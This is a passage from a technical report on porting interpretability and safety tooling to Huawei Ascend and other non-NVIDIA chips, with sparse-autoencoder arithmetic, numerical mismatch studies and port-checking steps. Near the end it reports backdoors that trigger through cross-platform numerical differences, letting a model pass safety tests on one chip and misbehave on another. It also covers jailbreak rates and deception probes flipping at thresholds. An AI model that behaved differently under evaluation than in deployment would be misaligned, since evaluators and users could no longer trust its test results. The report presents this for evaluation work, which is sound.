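The first line inside the hook copies the activation and keeps the copy in the accelerator's memory. The second adds a steering direction v to the activation with a strength of 4, and PyTorch passes the result to the next layer. If the hook returned nothing, PyTorch would pass on the original activation instead. The code doesn't specify a chip, and when the model and v are both on an Ascend device, torch_npu handles the copy and the addition like any others.

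TransformerLens, an open-source library that Neel Nanda started, gives hooks standard names. Its developers rewrote each family of models so that intermediate results pass through labelled points. For example, `blocks.6.hook_resid_post` is the residual stream (the running total to which each block adds its output) after block 6. The same name works for many models, so a researcher can reuse a script. The rewritten code consists mostly of plain matrix operations, which helps when running it on an unfamiliar chip.

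nnsight, from David Bau's group at Northeastern University, takes the opposite approach. It leaves the model's original code in place and lets the researcher treat its internals as ordinary variables. It works on PyTorch models in general, so it should run on Ascend in eager mode, although that is a conclusion from its design and not from a test. nnsight can also send an experiment to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research service that hosts large models, and then the researcher's own chip hardly matters.

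Automatic device selection can cause problems that are easy to miss. TransformerLens has a helper function that looks for an NVIDIA or Apple chip and otherwise picks the CPU. The tutorials for SAELens, a widely used library for training and loading sparse autoencoders, use similar code. On an Ascend machine, a script with this code would run on the CPU without warning. The results would be correct, but the script would be slow. To use the Ascend chip, the researcher would have to set the device to "npu" by hand. On Apple chips, TransformerLens has had the worse problem of producing wrong numbers without an error message.

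### The arithmetic of a sparse autoencoder

Models pack many concepts into the same activations, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate them. In Llamascopium's standard example, x is an activation of 768 numbers from Pythia-160M, a small open model, and the SAE has eight times as many features, 6,144. The encoder gives each feature a score:

$$a = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}$$

A TopK SAE then keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero:

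$$z = \text{TopK}(a, k)$$

The decoder tries to rebuild the activation from the features that remain:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the two matrices and the two b vectors to make the reconstruction error small:

$$L_{\text{rec}} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

The example sets k to 50, so the SAE represents each activation with less than 1% of its features. Ideally, many features each correspond to one recognisable thing, such as French text or a closing bracket.

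Some features never make the top 50 and learn nothing. OpenMOSS's *Train Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to training with Llamascopium, describes a remedy called AuxK. The trainer treats a feature as dead after, typically, 10 million tokens without activity. It then has the dead features with the highest scores predict the error that the live ones left behind, e = x − x̂. If their prediction is ê, the full loss is

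$$L = L_{\text{rec}} + \alpha \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$$

with α usually 1/32. This adds about 10% to the computation.

Nearly all of an SAE's computation is matrix multiplication, which every accelerator does well. The selection step is less routine. With TopK, the chip has to find the 50 largest of 6,144 scores for each of the 4,096 activations in a batch. BatchTopK, a variant that OpenMOSS recommends for better results, picks the 204,800 largest of about 25 million scores across the whole batch. Google's SAEs use JumpReLU, which keeps any score above its feature's threshold without comparing features. A BatchTopK SAE can be converted to JumpReLU after training, so a chip with a slow selection kernel doesn't have to run that kernel every time someone uses the SAE.

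A transcoder is a similar network that predicts the output of part of a model from that part's input. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compared transcoders with SAEs on several small models. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, described each feature and then used the description to guess which texts activated it. On Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features and k set to 32, the guesses scored 79% for transcoders and 70% for SAEs. In Llamascopium, switching between the two takes little more than naming a different hook point for the target.

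An attribution graph is a map, for a single prompt, of how strongly features influenced one another and the model's answer. Building one takes a backward calculation as well as a forward one. A short hook in OpenMOSS's *Language Model SAEs*, the library's code under its former name, shows the trick. The hook reads x, runs the SAE and returns

$$\hat{x} + (x - \hat{x})$$

This expression equals x, so the model's output stays the same. But the code treats the part in brackets as a constant, so in the backward pass gradients flow only through the SAE's features. On Ascend, this requires backward kernels for every operation between the features and the output, even though nobody is training the model.

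### Llamascopium's Ascend option

OpenMOSS is a research group led by Xipeng Qiu at the Shanghai Innovation Institute that works closely with Fudan University and the company MOSI. Its interpretability library, Llamascopium, was formerly called Language-Model-SAEs. The library trains SAEs, transcoders, crosscoders, and Lorsa, a method that breaks attention layers into sparse units. OpenMOSS has used crosscoders to follow features through successive snapshots of a model in training. In February 2026 the group combined transcoders with Lorsa into what it calls complete replacement models, which let researchers trace a computation through the attention layers too.

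OpenMOSS built much of this on Western software. The group credits SAELens for the design. In *Models*, its reference for the library's classes, the parent class of every sparse dictionary (the general name for SAEs and their relatives) extends a TransformerLens class. Older releases, such as one of the *Language-Model-SAEs* packages, also included the group's modified copy of TransformerLens. A modified copy lets a group make changes without waiting for anyone, but the group then has to carry over later improvements itself.

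Users can now take activations directly from Hugging Face's Transformers library instead of TransformerLens. OpenMOSS gives three reasons to do so: new models appear in Transformers first, Transformers can use faster kernels, and TransformerLens rewrites the model's arithmetic, which slightly changes the results. In the 2025 code, however, the function that finds which words a feature promotes accepts only TransformerLens models.

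Users can install the Ascend option with one command, `pip install llamascopium[npu]`, according to OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium* documentation. The option most likely dates from 2025, because it is missing from an older README for OpenMOSS's *Language Model SAEs*, whose latest news item is from October 2024, but appears in a copy of the code whose latest item is from September 2025. That copy pairs PyTorch 2.6.0 with a release candidate of torch_npu, while the normal installation already used PyTorch 2.7.1.

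There is little sign of systematic testing on Ascend. When a developer changed the 2025 code, GitHub installed the normal version and ran only style and type checks. OpenMOSS had commented out the line that ran the unit tests and had marked the test for training an SAE as needing repair. The multi-chip tests use NVIDIA hardware if they find it and otherwise the CPU, so they could all pass on an Ascend server without using an NPU. OpenMOSS also warned at the time that some ways of splitting work between chips were broken because the group was short of time.

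The documentation's training examples all set the device to "cuda", and OpenMOSS's *Runners*, the reference for the main commands, lists "cuda" and "cpu" as the choices for training on several chips. The omission of "npu" may just be an oversight, since the code passes the setting straight to PyTorch, which should accept "npu" once torch_npu is loaded.

An installation option doesn't prove that anyone has used it. OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium* package page lists eight of the group's interpretability projects up to February 2026, but the short descriptions don't include the hardware used. Still, somebody chose a particular torch_npu release candidate, paired it with a CPU-only build of PyTorch and ruled out conflicting combinations, which people rarely do for a chip they have never tried. My best guess is that the group uses the chip occasionally and normally runs on CUDA.

 

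For larger SAEs, the library splits the work between chips. OpenMOSS's *Distributed Guidelines* describes eight chips arranged in two rows of four. Each row takes half of the activations, and each chip in a row holds a quarter of the parameters. PyTorch's DTensor type lets the code treat the pieces as one array. With 6,144 features, each chip would hold 1,536. Finding the 50 largest scores would mean comparing candidates from all four chips in a row, using the communication library NCCL or, on Ascend, HCCL. OpenMOSS found that some PyTorch operations mishandle split arrays, or waste time and memory on them, and wrote special code for those cases. Anyone who moves the library to Ascend has to test each case again.

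### Storing 800 million activations

Training an SAE takes a great many activations, which come from running the full model over a large amount of text. OpenMOSS's example uses 800 million tokens, with one activation for each token. At two bytes per number, a single layer of Pythia-160M produces

$$800 \times 10^6 \times 768 \times 2 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes}$$

or about 1.2 terabytes. Models with around 8 billion parameters often have activations of 4,096 numbers, which brings the total to about 6.6 terabytes for one layer and 210 for all 32. The finished Pythia SAE has only 9.4 million parameters and takes up 38 megabytes at four bytes each.

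Llamascopium can generate activations during training and discard them after use, so researchers don't have to store them all. It keeps a shuffled buffer of 16,384 activations, or 25 megabytes. OpenMOSS says training takes about six hours this way and about 30 minutes when the activations are already on disk. The shorter figure presumably excludes the time needed to generate and save them, so storing activations mainly helps researchers who train several SAEs on the same ones, for instance to compare values of k.

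To read 1.2 terabytes in 30 minutes, a disk must deliver about 0.7 gigabytes per second, which one good solid-state drive can manage. At 4,096 dimensions, finishing in the same time requires 3.6 gigabytes per second, about three times what a 10-gigabit network connection carries. Serious projects also use more text. Paulo and colleagues trained on 8 billion tokens, which would come to 12 terabytes per layer for Pythia-160M. A transcoder needs both input and output activations, which would take up twice that.

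The accelerator's own memory is less of a constraint. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model for which OpenMOSS has trained SAEs, takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The wider SAEs have about 131,000 features and 1.07 billion parameters each. Training also requires storing a gradient and two running averages for each SAE parameter, so at four bytes per number, the SAE needs 17 gigabytes. The feature scores for a batch of 4,096 activations take another 2 gigabytes. The total is about 35 gigabytes, which fits on one Ascend 910B with 64 gigabytes of memory.

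All these amounts are the same on NVIDIA hardware. Ascend users are more likely to lose time in the forward pass, because producing activations takes most of the training time. They will want the fastest kernels for it, but fast kernels often don't expose the activations.

### Sparse arrays and custom kernels

circuit-tracer, an open-source tool for making attribution graphs, came out in May 2025 from a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme. It stores transcoder activations as sparse arrays, which record only the non-zero entries and their positions. PyTorch's backend for Apple chips, MPS, had almost no support for these arrays at the time.

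A programmer, hdevalence (2025), proposed on GitHub to get around this by creating the sparse arrays on the CPU and doing the rest on the Apple GPU. On a MacBook Air, the time to run the whole tutorial fell from about 19 minutes on the CPU to less than one. Apple's CPU and GPU share memory, so moving data between them takes almost no time. An Ascend card has its own memory, so the same workaround would cause the same copying delays as torch_npu's CPU fallback.

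One of the tool's maintainers was keen to have the proposed change but couldn't test it at the time, and asked hdevalence to confirm that the tests passed and the notebooks ran. About two weeks later, another user reported that a test with Google's Gemma 2 2B model crashed on a Mac. The code change was small, and MacBooks are far easier to get than Ascend chips.

Custom kernels are another common obstacle. In the Pythia example, applying the full decoder takes 6,144 × 768, or about 4.7 million, multiplications per activation. Only 50 features are non-zero, so 38,400 would be enough. SAE developers often write a Triton kernel that skips the zeros and does about 1/123 of the arithmetic. In OpenMOSS's 2025 code, Triton is an optional extra that users can't install together with the Ascend option. To run the kernels on Ascend, somebody would have to adapt them to triton-ascend and test them.

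A missing kernel of this type is mostly an inconvenience, because ordinary matrix multiplication gives the same result apart from rounding. The extra work hardly matters for a small SAE, but it matters more for one with 131,000 features of 4,096 numbers each, where the full multiplication takes 537 million steps per activation. Writing the missing kernel is also the sort of self-contained task that AI agents already do well.

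### Hooks against fused kernels and graph mode

A fused kernel combines several operations and returns only the final result. LLaMA-Factory's *NPU Training*, the Ascend guide for a popular training program, lists fused versions of four model parts. One is for mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token to a few of many small sub-networks called experts. If a fused kernel computes all the experts together, a hook on one expert may never run.

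Attention is the best-known case. For each token, an attention layer computes a weight for every earlier token, and researchers often want to see the full table of these weights. With 8,192 tokens and 32 attention heads, the table takes up 4.3 gigabytes per layer at two bytes per number. FlashAttention and similar kernels compute it in small tiles and never store all of it, which is a large part of why they are fast. TransformerLens computes the full table so that a hook can read it. Researchers have to choose between speed and access to the table on NVIDIA chips too.

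Graph mode causes a different problem. On NVIDIA hardware, vLLM normally records the sequence of kernels for a step and then replays it without rerunning the Python code. A Python hook would run only during the recording, so the researcher might read old numbers or none. vLLM Ascend has a similar graph mode. Setting `enforce_eager=True` turns it off but makes the model run more slowly.

Even in eager mode, a hook written for Hugging Face models can read the wrong values in vLLM. In many vLLM models, a block returns its latest output and the residual stream as two separate arrays, because a fused kernel in the next block adds them together. A hook that reads only the first array gets only part of the residual stream, but the array has the expected shape and no error message appears.

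Several add-ons bring interpretability to vLLM, including nnsight and EasySteer, a steering tool from Zhejiang University. nnsight's vLLM mode has relied on eager execution, and EasySteer recommends it. Both are harder to move to Ascend than an ordinary hook. nnsight substitutes its own version of vLLM's GPU worker, the component that runs the model on one chip. vLLM Ascend replaces the same component with an NPU version, so somebody would have to merge the two. EasySteer comes with a modified copy of vLLM, which would have to match the version that the Ascend plug-in expects.

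Developers can also put a simple hook inside the graph. They reserve one array for a copy of the activation and another for the steering direction, then record the operations that copy the activation and add the direction to it. The chip repeats both operations at every step, and the researcher can change the direction between runs. This is enough for a linear probe or fixed steering. A hook that makes decisions in Python, such as one that steers only when the model starts to discuss explosives, won't work unless the developer can express the decision as array operations.

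Commercial pressure to speed up text generation may make it easier to run interpretability tools on other accelerators. Some methods for doing this, such as EAGLE-3, feed activations from a few of the large model's layers to a small model that guesses the next words. Serving programs that support such a method must already expose those activations, and an interpretability tool could read them at the same place.

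### Google's SAEs from TPUs

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope shows that large-scale interpretability is possible without CUDA. The first version, from 2024, has more than 400 SAEs and covers every layer of two Gemma 2 models. DeepMind trained them on TPUs and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, roughly 18,000 times as much as the Pythia example needs. DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes for Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025.

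DeepMind's researchers also had to deal with a compiler. JAX programs usually go through XLA, which merges operations much as graph mode does. A researcher can't simply attach a Python hook to a compiled JAX program. Instead, they write the model to return the activation they want to examine as an extra output, which the compiler then has to keep. They have to choose activations in advance, and changing the selection usually requires recompiling. DeepMind has published Penzai, a JAX library that makes it easier to take a model apart and replace pieces of it.

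Google designs the chips, develops the framework and employs the interpretability researchers, so its engineers can fix a problem at any level. In China, Huawei is in the best position to do something similar on Ascend. OpenMOSS, an academic group, has to work with whatever PyTorch, CANN and torch_npu offer. Gemma Scope is therefore better evidence of what can be done on another hardware stack than of how easily an outside group could do it.

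### Moving a trained SAE to another chip

Researchers can often avoid porting the training code, because a trained SAE is only a few arrays, which any framework that can multiply matrices can use. The model card for *SAE Res Qwen3.5 9B Base W64K L0 50*, from a set of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, lists four arrays per layer: the encoder and decoder matrices and their two bias vectors. With 65,536 features and activations of 4,096 numbers, each layer's SAE has 537 million parameters and takes up about 2.1 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter.

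Llamascopium can load SAEs trained with other tools. Its documentation includes an example that loads a Gemma Scope 2 SAE with about 16,000 features for a one-billion-parameter Gemma model. An SAE that Google trained with JAX could therefore run on a Huawei chip in Shanghai without anyone porting Google's training code. Llamascopium can also export its own SAEs to the SAELens format for use in other tools that support it.

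Interpretability tools already spread in the other direction too. OpenMOSS's Llama Scope is a set of 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, which anyone can view with just a web browser on the *Llama Scope* page of Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features.

The export to SAELens covers SAEs with ReLU (the simplest rule, which only sets negative scores to zero), JumpReLU or TopK, but OpenMOSS doesn't list its less common designs, such as Lorsa, as supported. Some SAEs also expect activations that the user has first divided by their average size in the training data. If the user forgets this step, the SAE still runs, but the wrong features may become active. Llamascopium can fold the scaling into the parameters before saving, which removes this risk.

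An SAE also fits only the model, and usually the layer, it was trained on, although it often remains useful after the model's post-training. When a laboratory releases a new base model, someone has to collect its activations and train new SAEs. A Chinese group with only Ascend chips can study Gemma or Llama with SAEs that others have trained, but for a new Chinese model it may have to wait for the developer or a group with more suitable hardware to train them.

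### Toolkits for Chinese frameworks

Chinese companies have also written interpretability tools for their own frameworks. Huawei made MindSpore XAI for MindSpore, its alternative to PyTorch, and Baidu made InterpretDL for PaddlePaddle. Both tools predate the current wave of work on language models and mainly explain individual predictions, for example by marking the parts of a photograph that led a classifier to label it "dog". MindSpore XAI was the closest thing to an interpretability toolkit designed for Huawei's Ascend chips, since Huawei built MindSpore around them.

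Development of both toolkits seems to have largely stopped after about 2022 or 2023, and neither became a standard tool for SAEs or attribution graphs. OpenMOSS, a Chinese group, chose PyTorch and TransformerLens instead and added Ascend support through torch_npu. This gives the group quick access to new Western methods, but its work on Ascend depends on how well Huawei keeps up with PyTorch.

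## When the same model gives different numbers on different chips

Most differences between one model's results on two chips come from rounding, which changes the last digits of nearly every number and occasionally a whole answer. The rest come from bugs, which can make the output meaningless without any error message. Moving a language model between GPUs has usually changed its average scores very little. Ascend has had more faulty operations than AMD's or Intel's chips, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of one model's refusals on Ascend and NVIDIA hardware.

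### Rounding and the order of additions

Most language models run in bfloat16 (BF16), a format with 16 bits per number: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the digits. Seven bits leave wide gaps between neighbouring numbers, so between 256 and 512, BF16 can represent only even numbers.

Suppose a chip adds 256 + 1 + 1 and rounds to BF16 after each step. Going left to right, the first sum is 257, exactly halfway between 256 and 258. The usual rule for ties picks the neighbour whose last binary digit is zero, which is 256. Adding the second 1 gives 256 again. If the chip adds 1 + 1 first, it gets 258:

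$$(256 + 1) + 1 \rightarrow 256, \qquad 256 + (1 + 1) \rightarrow 258$$

Real kernels are usually more precise. They multiply BF16 numbers but often keep the running total in FP32, a 32-bit format with 23 bits for the digits, where both orders of addition give 258. The kernel then rounds the total to BF16 before passing it on. If one chip's total is 256.99997 and another's is 257.00003, the first becomes 256 and the second 258. Few totals fall that close to a rounding boundary, but a model with 8 billion parameters computes more than a million totals for every token, and each layer uses the previous layer's output.

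Fuadi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models*, looked for the source of numerical differences between an NVIDIA A100 and an AMD MI210. They ran one matrix multiplication in three ways. More than 90% of the 15,552 results differed when each chip used its maker's own library, and also when both used a Triton kernel that processed the tiles in a fixed order. The results matched exactly only when each chip added the products one at a time in the same order. The differences therefore arise inside the chips' matrix instructions, which no PyTorch setting controls. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes kernels that give identical bits on different GPU architectures by using only standard multiply-and-add instructions, which presumably means giving up the much faster matrix units.

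Formats also differ in range. FP16, the other common 16-bit format, has finer steps than BF16 but can't go above 65,504. An activation in Jais 8B, an Arabic-centred model that Fuadi and colleagues tested, reaches about 120,000, so the model breaks down in FP16. Hardware can also limit the choice of format. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) could compare BF16 with FP16 only on newer NVIDIA GPUs and had to use FP16 and FP32 on the older T4. Huawei's older Ascend 910A has no matrix units for FP32, and *SGEMM-cube* (2025) shows how to approximate FP32 multiplication with the chip's FP16 units.

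A range problem may explain an error that a user reported on Apple's developer forum. In the thread *MPS bf16 softmax produces NaN on M5 Max (regression from M4)*, the user blamed Apple's kernels for invalid values in softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. An Apple engineer found no errors with ordinary inputs. But programs often hide a token by giving it a score of minus one billion, which became minus infinity in FP16. If a program hides every token in a row of scores, softmax has to subtract minus infinity from itself, which has no valid answer.

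Softmax also needs exponentials, which chips approximate with short formulas or lookup tables. Each maker chooses its own approximation, so the last digits can differ even when two chips add everything in the same order.

### Faulty kernels

Rounding errors are small and go in both directions, but a faulty kernel can be wrong by any amount. In *Mind the Gap*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025) searched for such faults by stitching pieces of about 4,000 real models into 100,000 test models and running them with random inputs on five chips. They counted an output as different only if it differed from NVIDIA's by more than a small tolerance. Of the 87,840 test models that ran on every chip, 0.2% gave a different output on AMD's MI300X, 0.4% on Intel's Max 1100, 5.1% on Huawei's Ascend 910B and 14.1% on Apple's M4 Pro.

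These figures don't mean that one language model in twenty fails on Ascend, because the test models combined operations in ways no sensible developer would, and the software dates from mid-2025. Wen and colleagues found 13 faulty operations on Ascend, most of them backward versions, which matter for training and attribution graphs. One was supposed to return positions as 64-bit integers but returned 8-bit ones, which can't hold values above 255. Some Ascend operations also converted 64-bit decimals to a less precise format without warning. When the researchers compiled models whose results had matched on every chip in eager mode, about 1.1% gave different results on Ascend, and about the same share did on the Mac.

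Results on Ascend can also match those on a CPU almost perfectly. *AscendMOEA* (2026) ran evolutionary search algorithms in FP32 on both. The final quality scores were identical to the last stored digit across 17,000 to 19,500 pairs of runs, depending on the measure. These algorithms are much simpler than a language model and didn't use 16-bit arithmetic.

Large models need more software, which creates more places for errors. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes running two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 16 Ascend 910 chips, one that scored other models' answers for safety and one that could read images. The image model was too big for eight chips, so Yu put its early layers on one group of chips and its later layers on another. The model passes several parallel streams of activations from layer to layer. Between the two groups,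 the vLLM Ascend plug-in merged the streams into one and then copied it back out. This made the streams identical, and the model kept answering with corrupted activations.

Yu needed twelve patches to get both models working and describes many of the hardest bugs as silent corruption of this kind. Afterwards, the image model matched or beat its reference scores on two benchmarks. Yu gives no such comparison for the safety scorer, so it isn't clear whether the scorer would have given the same results on NVIDIA hardware.

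### GPT-2 on a Mac

The clearest example of a silent failure in an interpretability tool comes from Apple's chips. These aren't a national ecosystem like Ascend, so the case shows only what type of failure can happen. In *MPS (Apple Silicon) backend produces silently incorrect model outputs* (issue 1178 on TransformerLens's GitHub page), the user pbalogh reports running the small version of GPT-2 on a Mac mini with an M4 chip. The prompt, taken from a standard interpretability test, was "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". Researchers measure the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John".

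| | CPU | Apple GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Mary" | 67.7% | 0.00% |
| Probability of "John" | 2.4% | 0.01% |
| Logit difference | +3.36 | −0.99 |
| Most likely next word | Mary | the |
| Accuracy on the test | 100% | 0% |

GPT-2 had stopped working, and neither name had any real chance of coming next, but someone who looked only at the logit difference might have concluded that the model prefers "John". There was no warning, and pbalogh had already run about 100 experiments that turned out to be worthless. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another to find out which parts of a model matter.

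pbalogh blames PyTorch's Apple backend, not TransformerLens, and points to dozens of open reports of silent errors there, but didn't identify the operation that failed in this case. The issue proposes that TransformerLens warn Mac users, run the Mary and John test automatically and perhaps use the CPU by default. The test would be just as useful on Ascend. It takes seconds and would have caught this failure before the first experiment.

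### How much results change between GPUs

Even when a port has no bugs, rounding differences can change a model's answers. Models write one token at a time, so one different token can change the rest of the answer. This happens even with greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely token and should in theory produce the same answer every time.

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models in twelve set-ups, which combined two NVIDIA GPU types (A100 and L40S), two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes (the number of prompts that the chip processes together). In one example, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one set-up, while in another "have" was ahead by 0.01 percentage points. The scores of a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2024, a maths competition, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage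 points in BF16 and zero in FP32. The competition has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is fewer than three of them. On a 500-problem maths test, the standard deviation was about one point. Both figures combine the effects of GPU type, batch size and the number of GPUs.

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, make it possible to separate the chip from the software. They ran the same models through six programs on an H100 and repeated one maths benchmark on an L40, an NVIDIA GPU with a different architecture. These are the scores of the same distilled reasoning model:

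| Program | H100 | L40 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 78.5% | 78.0% |
| llama.cpp | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| LMDeploy | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| Ollama | 61.9% | 61.7% |
| SGLang | 78.2% | 78.9% |
| vLLM | 78.3% | 78.5% |

Changing the GPU moved every score by less than one point, while changing the program that ran the model moved scores by up to 17 points. Much of that larger gap was unrelated to arithmetic. Ollama penalises repeated words by default, and turning this off raised the score by 11.7 points. Ollama also inserted an extra token at the start of the prompt, and removing it raised the score by 7.4 points. A team that moves from an NVIDIA GPU to Ascend usually changes its software as well, and could easily blame the chip for a change in scores caused by software behaviour like this.

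Both GPUs in that comparison were NVIDIA's. Fuadi and colleagues compared the A100 with the AMD chip on four models and found that between 6% and 14% of the raw output scores matched bit for bit. Jais still gave the same response on both chips 93.5% of the time, but its responses averaged only 12.5 tokens. OLMoE, which wrote 1,024 tokens every time, gave the same response 34% of the time. Its match rate rose to 98.4% when both chips used FP32 arithmetic.

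In the same study, a small student model learned to copy OLMoE's probabilities, once with OLMoE running on the NVIDIA chip and once with it running on the AMD chip. The two students answered 431 questions (3.1%) differently on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, although their accuracy differed by only 0.2 points. By comparison, reordering the training data changed 2,445 answers.

*Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the report on Ant Group's Ling 2.0 models, provides similar evidence from a large developer. It compares training on NVIDIA's Hopper chips and on other GPUs, and the losses differed by less than one-thousandth on average. That is about as close as anyone needs for training, although an average near zero can hide larger differences at single steps, and Ant's engineers had worked to align the two platforms.

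Other kinds of model can be more sensitive to the hardware they run on. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) found that AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, can rank a different prediction first depending on whether it runs on TPUs, GPUs or CPUs, even with the same random seed.

### Refusals and safety scores

There is little direct evidence on safety. Pape and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. On one GPU type, the success rate against the distilled reasoning model varied by 8.9 points between programs, while Llama 3.1 8B resisted consistently in every program. They investigated the causes of variation only on the maths and science benchmarks, so default settings may explain most of the 8.9-point difference.

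*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) gives a better idea of what rounding alone can do. The study changed how many prompts the chip processed together, which changes the order of additions and therefore the rounding, and checked whether models still refused the same requests. In three small models, automatic scoring flagged 63 changes, and manual review confirmed 17 of them, or about 0.16% of the full set. Across 15 models, the rate by automatic scoring ranged from zero to 2.39%, and changes from compliance to refusal were about twice as common as the reverse.

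To test the cause, Kadadekar reran 55 suspicious cases on an H100. The label changed in 22 of them with normal kernels, and in none with kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size.

This experiment didn't change chips, but a correct port to Ascend would also change the order of additions. I would guess that it would alter refusals at a similarly low rate, perhaps two in every 1,000 prompts for a typical model and many more for an unstable one. This estimate doesn't cover a port with a faulty kernel, which could change refusals by any amount.

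Deliberate attacks are a more serious concern than rounding. Pape and colleagues cite recent security research in which attackers hide a backdoor in a model and use numerical differences between platforms to activate it. Such a model could pass every safety test on an NVIDIA GPU but misbehave on the chip that serves its users. Evaluators who don't trust a model's developer therefore have good reason to test the model on the hardware where it will run.

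### Near-ties in features and probes

A TopK SAE keeps only the highest-scoring features, so small numerical differences can change which ones it keeps. Suppose it keeps 50 features, and the candidates for the last place score 3.02 and 3.01. In BF16 both round to 3.015625, so the kernel's tie-breaking rule determines which feature survives. Pape and colleagues found that programs also break ties differently when choosing tokens. PyTorch takes the lowest-numbered of the tied tokens, while LMDeploy's kernel picked one arbitrarily. Making LMDeploy follow PyTorch's rule lowered one model's score on a science benchmark by 3.5 points.

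No one seems to have published measurements of SAE features across chips. The closest substitute is the router in a mixture-of-experts model, which also keeps the highest of many scores. In OLMoE's first layer, the experts selected on the NVIDIA and AMD chips matched 99.5% of the time. When Fuadi and colleagues switched only the AMD chip to FP32, agreement fell to 92.9%. Anyone comparing SAE features between chips should therefore use the same number format on both, even if one chip supports a more precise format.

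Swapping the last feature selected for the next one in the ranking hardly affects the SAE's reconstruction, since the two had nearly equal scores. The swap matters more when a researcher reports that a particular feature was active, or when a monitor raises an alarm because one is. Because BatchTopK ranks a whole batch at once, a small change in one token's activations can even deactivate a feature on another token.

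A linear probe usually has a threshold. For example, a probe might flag a response as deceptive when it puts the probability of deception above 0.9. A raw score of 2.21 on one chip gives a probability of 0.901, so the probe flags the response, but a score of 2.18 on another chip gives 0.898, so it doesn't. Random rounding errors mostly cancel out over thousands of activations, so they affect only borderline cases. A systematic error can shift all the scores in one direction and change the rate of false alarms. This is easy to fix by running labelled examples on the new chip and resetting the threshold.

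### Checking a port

A useful check starts with the model's arithmetic and ends with its behaviour. Yu recommends comparing the model on a new accelerator with a trusted CUDA or CPU version, layer by layer, and Wen and colleagues used a similar method to find faults. Adding the lessons of the other studies gives three steps.

1. **Compare with a CPU.** Run a few dozen prompts on a CPU in FP32 and on the new chip in eager mode, one prompt at a time. First make sure that both receive exactly the same token numbers, which would catch an extra token like Ollama's. Then compare the probabilities of the next token. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 32 gigabytes of ordinary memory for this. If an NVIDIA GPU is available, run it in the same 16-bit format as the new chip, to find out how much difference is normal.

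2. **Compare activations layer by layer.** Save the activation after each layer on both devices and compute the relative error:

$$r_\ell = \frac{\lVert h_\ell^{\text{chip}} - h_\ell^{\text{CPU}} \rVert_2}{\lVert h_\ell^{\text{CPU}} \rVert_2}$$

Rounding a number to BF16 can change it by up to 0.4%, so an error of a percent or so that grows slowly is not a concern. Pape and colleagues saw this kind of gradual drift, which no single layer caused. A sudden jump from 1% to 40% at one layer suggests a bug. An engineer can confirm it by giving that layer the CPU's input on both devices, so that earlier errors can't contribute, and then testing its operations one by one. Tools that need gradients require the same check on the backward pass. For an SAE, the engineer can count how many active features the two devices share.

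3. **Compare results on the real task.** Run the same safety prompts on both chips and count the changes in each direction, because equal totals can hide many that cancel out. Include ordinary questions as a control, and read the changed answers, since most of the changes that Kadadekar reviewed were scoring errors. Repeating the test on the old chip with another batch size shows how much variation was there already. Even if none of 1,000 prompts changes, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

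A test that required bit-identical outputs would reject almost every port, including good ones. For Jais, using FP32 arithmetic on the AMD chip raised the share of output scores that exactly matched NVIDIA's only from 9% to 11%, but it brought the probabilities 37% closer to NVIDIA's by a standard measure.

The last step should use the real service's settings, including graph mode, the full number of chips and realistic traffic. Yu found that a model could start up normally and then fail on its first real prompt, because the start-up test ran different code. It's easiest to add these settings one at a time, repeating the check after each one and after every update to CANN, torch_npu or the serving program.

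## Safety training on Huawei Ascend chips

Ascend chips can run every stage of safety training. In 2025, Huawei and Zhejiang University used about 1,000 of them to retrain DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Supervised training is the easiest stage to port and reinforcement learning is the hardest, because reinforcement learning uses separate programs to train the model and generate text, and must repeatedly copy the model's parameters between them. The published results are not detailed enough to show how well the retrained model resists requests for help with weapons or hacking.

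### Supervised examples, preferences and rewards

Safety training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts together with the answers they want, such as a request for a nerve agent recipe and a polite refusal. Training then makes each answer more likely, token by token:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and π is the probability that the model with parameters θ assigns to the next token. The text is fixed in advance, so the chips only run forward and backward passes through the model.

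Memory is the main constraint. A common set-up needs 16 bytes for each parameter: two for the parameter, two for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy and two running averages. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs 128 gigabytes before counting activations, which fills two 64-gigabyte Ascend 910Bs. LoRA needs less memory because it freezes the model and trains small matrices added to it. *NPU Support*, the Ascend guide for ms-swift, a training library from Alibaba's ModelScope community, reports that LoRA training of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 28 gigabytes on one 910B3. One example run takes eight hours on one chip, or two hours on four.

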